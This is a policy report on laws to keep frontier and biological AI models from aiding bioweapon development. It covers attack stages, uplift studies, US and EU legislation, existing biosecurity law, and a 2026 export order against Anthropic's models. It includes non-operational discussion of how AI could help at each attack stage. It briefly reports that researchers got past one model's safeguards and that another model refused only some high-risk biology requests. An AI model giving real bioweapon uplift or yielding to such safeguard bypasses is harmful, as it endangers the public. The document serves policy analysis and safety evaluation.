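# Laws to keep frontier AI models from helping to make biological weapons: what governments could require of developers

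## How AI could contribute to a biological attack, and who could be regulated

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin from a living thing, that someone spreads to harm people, animals or crops. Making one takes knowledge, materials and practical skill, and few people have all three. Artificial intelligence (AI) could supply some of the knowledge and perhaps some of the skill. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have been deciding what to require of the companies that build the most capable AI models, to keep those models from helping anyone make or release such a weapon.

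Two kinds of AI could contribute to a biological attack. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. A biological AI tool is a model that is trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. A model's developer is whoever trains it.

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, making it an open-weight model, and cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Laws use it as a rough measure of capability because a developer can calculate it before testing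 the model. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help: refusals trained into the model, filters on questions and answers, and checks on who holds an account.

### From intent to attack

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the stages of a biological attack: information gathering, biological design, procurement, synthesis, testing, scale-up and release. Five stages are enough for writing a law: planning, design, acquiring material, production and release.

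Planning is the stage where a general-purpose model can most obviously help. It can gather scattered literature, explain it at the reader's level and answer follow-up questions, which a search engine does badly. This stage is hard to regulate because nearly all of this help is ordinary teaching, and a dangerous request can look the same as a student's.

Many attackers would use an organism that already exists, and biological AI tools would add little for them. The tools matter to someone who wants to modify an organism or create one. Chan and colleagues arrange the relevant abilities in a hierarchy, from predicting a molecule's structure, through designing a working protein and writing a whole genome, to producing a living organism with hazardous properties. Researchers have already demonstrated a good part of this hierarchy. They used two genome models, Evo and Evo 2, to generate complete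 genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses were viable in the laboratory. No published study has yet taken an AI design for a new human pathogen through to laboratory validation, and a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous.

Acquiring material is a physical step, and one way to do it is to order custom-made DNA. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a computer file into a molecule. A model can give advice about this stage, but someone else still has to fill the order.

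Production covers making the organism or toxin, keeping it intact, testing it and making enough of it. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and papers leave it out. A general-purpose model can help by suggesting why an experiment failed. Bench work still remains a substantial barrier in controlled laboratory studies (the next section discusses how far to trust them). Automation could lower that barrier. In three validation experiments that Chan and colleagues describe, scripts from an OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequence. Release is a separate practical problem. A general-purpose model might answer questions about it, but a biological AI tool would have little to contribute.

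An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that someone has an 80% chance at each of four stages and a 5% chance at production. The overall chance is about 2%. Help that makes the four easier stages certain raises it to 5%, while help that raises production alone from 5% to 50% raises it to about 20%. So a model that helps rescue failed experiments may add much more risk than a more impressive one that explains biology well, if explanation was never the obstacle. The same arithmetic helps defenders, because a strong enough control at one stage protects against weakness at the others. This calculation leaves out repeated attempts, and a model's continued advice is most valuable to someone who keeps trying.

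### Novices and experts

How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. Uplift is the usual term for how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means, such as a web search. A complete beginner might gain basic competence. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university biology may gain more than beginners do, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers, and that an expert from a neighbouring field can use a model to work in an unfamiliar one. A specialist mostly gains speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but a biological AI tool might also provide a design that nobody could have produced before. States already have more capability and so gain less in relative terms, though a modest improvement to a well-equipped programme could matter more in absolute terms.

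These are different problems for a legislator. The novice problem involves many people, a few widely used products and knowledge that specialists already have. Safeguards on those products suit this problem well and burden legitimate users fairly little, since few beginners have a pressing need for detailed help with dangerous organisms. A test for this problem measures whether the model enables an untrained person to do more than they could with the internet alone.

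The risk that AI will help experts make biological weapons involves few people, and their requests resemble legitimate research, which accounts for most requests of this kind. Refusing all such requests would most hinder scientists who develop vaccines and treatments. Checking users' identities, controlling access to particular tools and screening DNA orders all look more promising. A law that requires testing only for help to beginners could allow a model that gives experts substantial help.

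The developers differ too. A handful of large companies train frontier models, whereas a survey cited by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 biological AI tools across 76 countries. The survey examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A law that covers only general-purpose models trained with enormous amounts of compute will miss most biological tools, even if it includes provisions on biology.

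### What each actor can see and stop

Between the model and the attack stand several parties whom a law could address, and none of them has a view of the whole.

When people use a model through the developer's own service, every question passes through servers the developer controls, so the developer can see the conversation, filter questions, withhold answers and suspend accounts. It can also test the model before any outsider uses it. However, it cannot see what happens in the laboratory, and it often knows little about who the customer is.

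Many developers rent their computers from a cloud provider. The provider knows which customers are running very large jobs and for how long, so it could alert a government to a large undeclared training run. It can also cut off a customer's service. It does not normally inspect what its customers compute, and they would object if it did.

Product builders put somebody else's model inside their own application, such as a research assistant for drug companies. They may know their customers well and have contracts with them, while the developer sees only requests from one corporate account. A law that places every duty on the developer makes no use of that knowledge, but shifting the duties to product builders would mean regulating thousands of firms, most of which cannot change the underlying model.

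Only the user knows what the request is for. The threat of criminal punishment is enough to deter many people, but it does little to stop someone who expects to escape punishment or does not care about it.

Companies that make DNA to order see the sequence and the customer's details, but not the customer's conversations with an AI model, and they can refuse to fill the order. Checking orders and customers is called synthesis screening. According to Chan and colleagues, it has often relied on similarity to known hazards, so unfamiliar designs are a growing problem. Benchtop synthesis machines also let users make some DNA themselves instead of ordering it.

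A laboratory can monitor and restrict people, materials and equipment. These controls are weakest against insiders, who already have permission to be there. Chan and colleagues add that insiders also make safeguards on the model less effective.

Developers of frontier models are the natural first target for a law because they are few and rich, they act early in the chain, and one change to a model protects against all its users at once. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties on developers alone, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, also covered compute providers and auditors. Regulating developers still leaves a large gap, because if someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware, the developer, the cloud provider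 and the product builder can no longer see what that person does. Only the DNA supplier and the laboratory can then notice anything.

### The laws and bills as they stand

No US federal statute yet governs how frontier developers handle biological risk, and existing federal measures are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which companies may give the government access to models before release. CSIS reports that five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have agreements with a federal testing centre.

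The states have gone further. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed the much lighter SB 53 a year later, and New York followed. Illinois became the third state when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since no large developer will stay out of all three states.

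Congress could override these state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It included a three-year preemption, during which federal law would override state law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's official *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the bill's preemption clause. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that no AI bill from that summer's committee work had reached the House floor by mid-September.

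Of the other federal bills, one Republican's AI Incident Reporting Act is narrower. It would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is far more drastic. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) says it would halt the building of AI data centers until Congress provides for, among other things, federal review and approval of AI products before release.

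All these bills will lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced. The Democrats, who won both houses in November 2026, will then control the committees and the timetable. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Trahan plans legislation to have independent experts evaluate leading models against safety standards and to clarify when companies are liable for harm. It says any such bill is unlikely to become law while President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, can veto it.

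Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, is more hopeful and expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. On Hashim's early count of up to 56 Senate and 261 House seats, Democrats would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A strong bill could therefore well reach the president's desk, but whether it would become law is uncertain. The FRONTIER Act is best read as a starting text for that bill.

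**Main measures and their status on 5 December 2026**

| Measure | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked by President Trump, January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Vetoed by Governor Newsom, September 2024 |
| Federal ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | 2025 | Dropped by Congress |
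| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | In use; voluntary |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | September 2025 | Not enacted; lapses 3 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (H.R. 9442, S. 4214) | 2026 | Not enacted; lapses 3 January 2027 |
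| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | June 2026 | Not enacted; lapses 3 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | July 2026 | Not enacted; lapses 3 January 2027 |

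## Weighing the evidence that AI raises the risk

Directly testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons would be unethical, so researchers rely on indirect tests. They ask models hard questions about laboratory work, have beginners solve problems or write attack plans at a computer, and observe beginners attempting harmless laboratory work. Models now outscore experts on the questions, and beginners with a model do far better at most of the computer tasks. But in the largest laboratory trial, beginners with a model completed the work about as rarely as those without one. Much of the dispute over legislation is about which of these results should count for more.

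### Tests of expert knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote the questions and left out openly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others, so a blind guess on a question with six statements succeeds one time in 64. In 2025 the leading model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions within their own fields, according to Chan and colleagues.

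Open-weight models now do this well too. The developer Reflection compared 13 models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On the 107 questions that need no images, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and Reflection's own Beam scored 52%, while experts scored 21.1%. All 13 models scored between 48% and 61% on a companion test, which covers laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that released the test, says that a score of 31% is higher than the median expert's score on questions from their own field.

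Legislators can conclude from these scores that the knowledge is in the models, including those anyone can download. The scores don't measure how much of that knowledge a beginner could draw out and use, which requires studies of people.

### Beginners at a computer

The first controlled studies found little. RAND, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone, and saw no significant difference between their plans. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 experts and 50 students. Those who had GPT-4 did slightly better, but the advantage was not significant once OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Both studies date from 2024. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, list them beside a 2025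 trial by Anthropic, in which people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as people without it. That trial had only eight to ten people per group. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual legal grouping of weapons of mass destruction.)

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, more than a threefold increase. The paper describes the novices with AI as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices with AI did better than the experts, who scored 22.2% with 15 to 30 minutes per question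 and free use of the internet.

Only ten people, none with a science background, answered all the written tests, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. It is hard to doubt that AI helped overall, because it did so on seven of the eight problem sets. On the eighth, a virology design task, Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, and AI made no clear difference. This suggests that much of a model's value to a beginner comes from finding and explaining the right source, although an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also make that result harder to interpret.

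On most tests, the models alone did better than the novices using them. The novices often failed to get a model's best answer, or got it and did not trust it. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use AI better, even if the models stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is limited evidence that the safeguards are weak, because some of those participants may never have triggered a refusal.

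The largest planning study, however, found that AI gave no material uplift in biology. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, collected attack plans from 527 participants, 139 of them in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a biology degree. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people. Some planned with the internet alone, some with a pre-release model, and some first without the model and then with it. Experts who did not know which plans had been made with AI judged the accuracy, completeness and likely success of each stage. The study did find some material uplift for radiological weapons, and Amazon retrained the model and tested it again before wider release.

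The study counted a gain as "material" only if it was statistically significant, appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans, and was at least a tenth of the rating scale, which for a probability is ten percentage points. The technical experts gave the AI-assisted biology plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. If AI had doubled that chance from 3.5% to 7%, the gain would not have counted as material. The study is therefore good evidence against a large improvement in planning, but much weaker evidence about the small absolute increases that matter when the harm is catastrophic.

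### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of hands-on work. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks were harmless substitutes for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

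Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it. The AI group made more partial progress, with a larger share of its members reaching each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (success is less likely with AI) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial had produced very few successes, so it deserves less weight than the main result, which came from an analysis they had specified in advance.

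A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory seems to show more benefit from using AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, against one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, and the paper's totals after a second attempt do not add up. The pilot is most useful for its observations of how people worked with the AI. An earlier version of the assistant, which could see and speak, repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none, and users of o1 complained that its long answers slowed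 them down.

The table sets the results of Zhang and colleagues, at a computer, beside those of the two laboratory studies.

**Novices' results with and without AI**

| Task | Setting | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Computer | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human-pathogen questions | Computer | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Designing DNA fragments | Computer | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Virology design, key paper supplied | Computer | 58.2% | 53.4% |
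| Protein production, first attempt | Los Alamos laboratory | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Growing cells | Active Site laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core tasks | Active Site laboratory | 6.6% | 5.2% |

### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

Some of the gap arises because laboratory work requires skills that text doesn't convey very well, such as handling cells cleanly and noticing when they look unhealthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Benchmark questions also use expert vocabulary and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. Four in ten of the people with AI never uploaded a picture to a model. Beginners also had difficulty catching the models' mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences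 and materials, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the other group did.

The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to acquire anything suspicious. But they worked alone, with only four hours of training in how to use AI, and had eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take a year.

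Most of the trial also used older models, released in the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Models have improved a great deal since, including at the sequence analysis that the AI group struggled with. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case at the frontier.

The size of the trial matters at least as much. Suppose that 5% of beginners succeed without AI and that AI doubles this to 10%. Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then about

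(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference to be detected. With 77 people per group, the chance of detecting this doubling is only about 22%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect. They assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group are enough to detect. The tasks proved far harder than they or the forecasters they surveyed had expected. They later calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

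So a small trial that finds no difference can rule out a large effect, but not a small one. By the same formula, about 75 people per group are enough to detect a rise from 5% to 20%. The Active Site result therefore makes it very unlikely that the models of 2025 could raise an untrained person's chance of production from 5% to 50%, the increase used as an illustration in the previous section.

Someone might begin by thinking that no effect and a doubling from 5% to 10% were equally likely. Learning only that the difference was not significant should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 45%. The actual count is more informative. Four successes among 77 people are about three times as likely if the true rate is 5% as if it is 10%, which lowers the probability of a doubling to about 24%. That is real evidence against a doubling, though far from proof, and the AI group's better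 progress on intermediate steps should raise the probability somewhat.

### What developers have concluded about their own models

Developers can run tests that outsiders cannot, and during 2025 several of them became less confident that their models were harmless. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it switched on stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that multiple companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests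 could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

These were precautions against a danger that had not been ruled out. They do not show that the danger exists, so legislators should not cite such releases as proof of uplift.

The 2026 statements are more definite. Anthropic now uses one threshold, CB-1, for help with known chemical and biological weapons and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. According to its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It treats the stronger Mythos 5 the same way, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons.

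The evidence from novices has almost no bearing on well-resourced attackers. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with biology degrees, and Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A lack of hands-on skill held these beginners back, but specialists already have that skill, so for them the high scores on expert questions may be a better guide than the laboratory trials.

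Outsiders can check only part of these judgements. Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.1, a later version, stays below CB-2. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence and noted that this decision depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Such evaluations are hard to repeat for every new model. Developers' conclusions also assume that safeguards hold, but test results for safeguards are uneven. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

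Reflection had thinner evidence for its conclusion that neither Beam nor Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, offers novices material uplift. It gave 20 people without science backgrounds five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. No group worked without AI, so the trial could compare the two models but not measure uplift from either. Still, the zeros suggest that five hours with a model will not make up for a complete lack of training.

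A developer has incentives to slant its findings in either direction, since it can release a model more easily if the results are reassuring and promote the model as highly capable if they are alarming. This is a reason to let someone else see the underlying data, whatever the results.

### Acting on capability tests or waiting for proof

Peppin and colleagues set out the sceptics' case in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They found the existing research immature, often speculative and weak in its methods, and concluded that the language models and biological tools then available posed no immediate risk. That was a fair reading in 2024, when the main controlled studies were RAND's and OpenAI's. Sceptics can now also cite the Active Site trial and the Amazon study, both larger and better designed than any study available to Peppin and colleagues.

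They can also point to a database of past plots, cited by Gupta and colleagues, which lists 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent. Only 23 led to actual use, and none caused 100 or more casualties. Most plotters failed for reasons that better information might not have fixed. A mistaken law would also hinder legitimate research.

Part of this case is out of date. The RAND study tested models from the summer of 2023, so its results are weak evidence about models that outscore virologists. The newer studies of novices are more relevant, but they don't rule out a modest effect and provide little evidence about the risk from trained people. The record of past plots shows only what people managed without these tools.

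Some researchers go further and argue that the barrier of hands-on skill was never as high as sceptics suppose. Chan and colleagues describe an analysis that found current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance does not mean a beginner will succeed, as the Active Site trial showed. In that trial, though, over half the people without AI managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

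Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for legislators. Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In biology, conclusive data will nearly always describe models that developers have already replaced. Proving a doubling from 5% to 10% would take a trial of some 860 people, more than five times the size of the Active Site trial. That trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, by which time developers had moved on to newer models. If a larger trial did show serious uplift from an open-weight model, nobody could recall the copies.

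Capability tests are quick enough to run before release, but they have a weakness as a legal trigger. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison beat the expert reference on human-pathogen questions, so a law that applied to any model better than experts would cover all of them, without separating the more dangerous from the less dangerous. Harder tests would help, as would trials that include people with relevant training. A later section discusses who should run tests and what a result should trigger.

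Whether the evidence justifies a law probably depends on what the law would require. Duties to test models, maintain safeguards and report test results are fairly cheap for companies as large as the frontier developers, and a legislature can relax them if larger trials find no effect. The evidence seems strong enough to justify those duties. It is much weaker grounds for keeping a model off the market because of a high test score alone, and anyone proposing that should have to show either a measured effect on what people can do or a specific reason to expect one.

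## What biosecurity law already covers, and where it leaves AI developers out

Duties on AI developers would add to the biosecurity law that governments have been building since the 1970s. Governments have banned biological weapons, licensed the laboratories that hold dangerous organisms, controlled exports and set conditions on risky research. Applying each regime to the same hypothetical case helps show what is missing. In this case, a company releases a general-purpose model that is good at biology. Someone the company has never heard of then uses the model, against the company's wishes, to plan an attack and work out why experiments keep failing.

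**Existing biosecurity regimes**

| Regime | What it controls | Who bears the duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons | States | No inspectors; a state can complain to the UN Security Council | None in the treaty |
| US criminal ban (18 U.S.C. 175) | Making or holding an agent or toxin as a weapon, or without a peaceful justification | Everyone | FBI and federal prosecutors | Up to life in prison; up to 10 years for unjustified possession |
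| US select agent rules | Holding, using or transferring listed organisms and toxins | Laboratories and their staff | Inspectors from the health and agriculture departments; the FBI vets people | Loss of registration, fines, up to five years in prison for unregistered possession |
| US export controls | Sending listed organisms, equipment or know-how abroad | Exporters | Commerce Department | Fines; up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
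| Australia Group | Shared export lists of some forty governments | Member governments | Members, informally | None; each member applies its own law |
| US oversight of risky research | Experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous | Federally funded institutions and researchers | Institutional committees and funding agencies | Loss of funding |

### Bans that depend on intent

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, commits its members never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than species, it covers organisms unknown when the treaty was written, including any designed with AI. But the treaty binds only states, so a company cannot violate it. Talks on a system of inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

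Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each member to take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its own territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have effective laws against non-state groups acquiring them. A government could present rules for AI developers as one way of meeting these obligations, but neither text mentions AI, and a court could not enforce either one against a developer.

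Congress carried out Article IV with the criminal ban in 18 U.S.C. 175. For the main offence, a person must act knowingly and the agent must be for use as a weapon. The company in the example has made no agent, so prosecutors would have to show that it aided someone else's crime, which normally requires an intention to help the crime succeed. Two other federal statutes come closer to covering the company's conduct because they apply to information. One punishes giving material support, including expert advice, for a biological attack, and the other punishes teaching others to make a weapon of mass destruction or distributing information about making one. Both still require that the defendant intended or knew of the criminal use.

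Laws that punish only knowing assistance can discourage developers from monitoring their users. If an employee reviewing conversations recognises a plot, the developer could commit a crime by continuing to serve that customer, whereas a developer that never looks is less likely to be prosecuted. Courts limit this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a person who deliberately avoids confirming a probable fact counts as knowing it. But the suspicion has to be fairly specific, and a general awareness that a few users among millions may be malicious would probably not be enough. An AI law can remove the incentive to avoid looking by requiring developers to monitor.

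### Rules that follow organisms, goods and grants

The select agent rules apply regardless of intent. Officials keep a list of several dozen organisms and toxins, and any laboratory that wants to hold one must register, appoint a responsible official, secure the material and admit inspectors. The FBI vets each person who will have access. A laboratory can lose its registration for carelessness alone, which the criminal ban does not penalize. However, the rules apply only to possession of the listed organisms and toxins. A model contains neither, so its developer has nothing to register unless it also runs a laboratory that works with them.

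Export controls come closest to covering a model, because they apply to know-how as well as goods. The Australia Group, founded in 1985, is an informal association of governments that agree on common lists of organisms, toxins and equipment. Each member decides on licences under its own law. The US rules also cover the technical knowledge needed to produce some listed items, and treat giving that knowledge to a foreign national inside the country as an export. In principle, a model's answer to a foreign user could therefore be an unlicensed export, and the government can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

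In practice, these rules constrain developers only weakly. They exclude published information, which is most of what a model learns from, and generally published software too, so they don't cover open-weight models. American companies and citizens may not support a biological weapons programme abroad, but this prohibition applies only if they know they are doing so or are aware that it is highly probable.

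The US government oversees risky research through its grants. A policy of May 2024 required federally funded institutions to review experiments that might make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. It encouraged but did not require them to oversee computer models, including AI models, that could directly enable the design of such a pathogen. A year later President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended funding for the most dangerous experiments and directed officials to revise or replace the policy. These rules have little effect on frontier developers, because training a general-purpose model is not an experiment on an organism and the large developers do not depend on federal grants for biology.

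A developer that is careless but not malicious therefore breaks none of these rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues more broadly that US biosecurity tools have not kept pace with technology or changing threats.

### The export order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to take two models off the market in a single evening. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its more capable Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so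 it switched both models off for everyone.

The dispute was about hacking, not biology. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

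Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for some activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce can send one when an activity may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and that it has often done so to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. An order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. The letter also relied on a power over emerging technologies that Commerce had never used before, according to an expert consulted by Reuters. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers normally use a model remotely and export rules do not control remote access.

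Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions on 18 June. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice as the statute requires, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

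Anthropic and the government settled the last question in private negotiations. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, after a shutdown of 18 days (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter against the technique that had set off the dispute. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, and Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal.

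An administration could try the same thing with a model that helped people make biological weapons. Its legal case would probably be stronger, since "is informed" letters exist partly to block exports that could contribute to such weapons, although the doubt about remote access would remain. But such an order is a poor fit for the problem. It distinguishes foreigners from Americans, while an attacker may be either. It also comes after release, which is too late for an open-weight model, and gives other developers no guidance. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

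### From voluntary screening to a federal requirement

Synthesis screening is the part of biosecurity law most like a frontier AI law, because it regulates companies that have many honest customers and, very occasionally, a dangerous one. Screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2002, researchers built a virus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. In 2009, several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check orders and customers.

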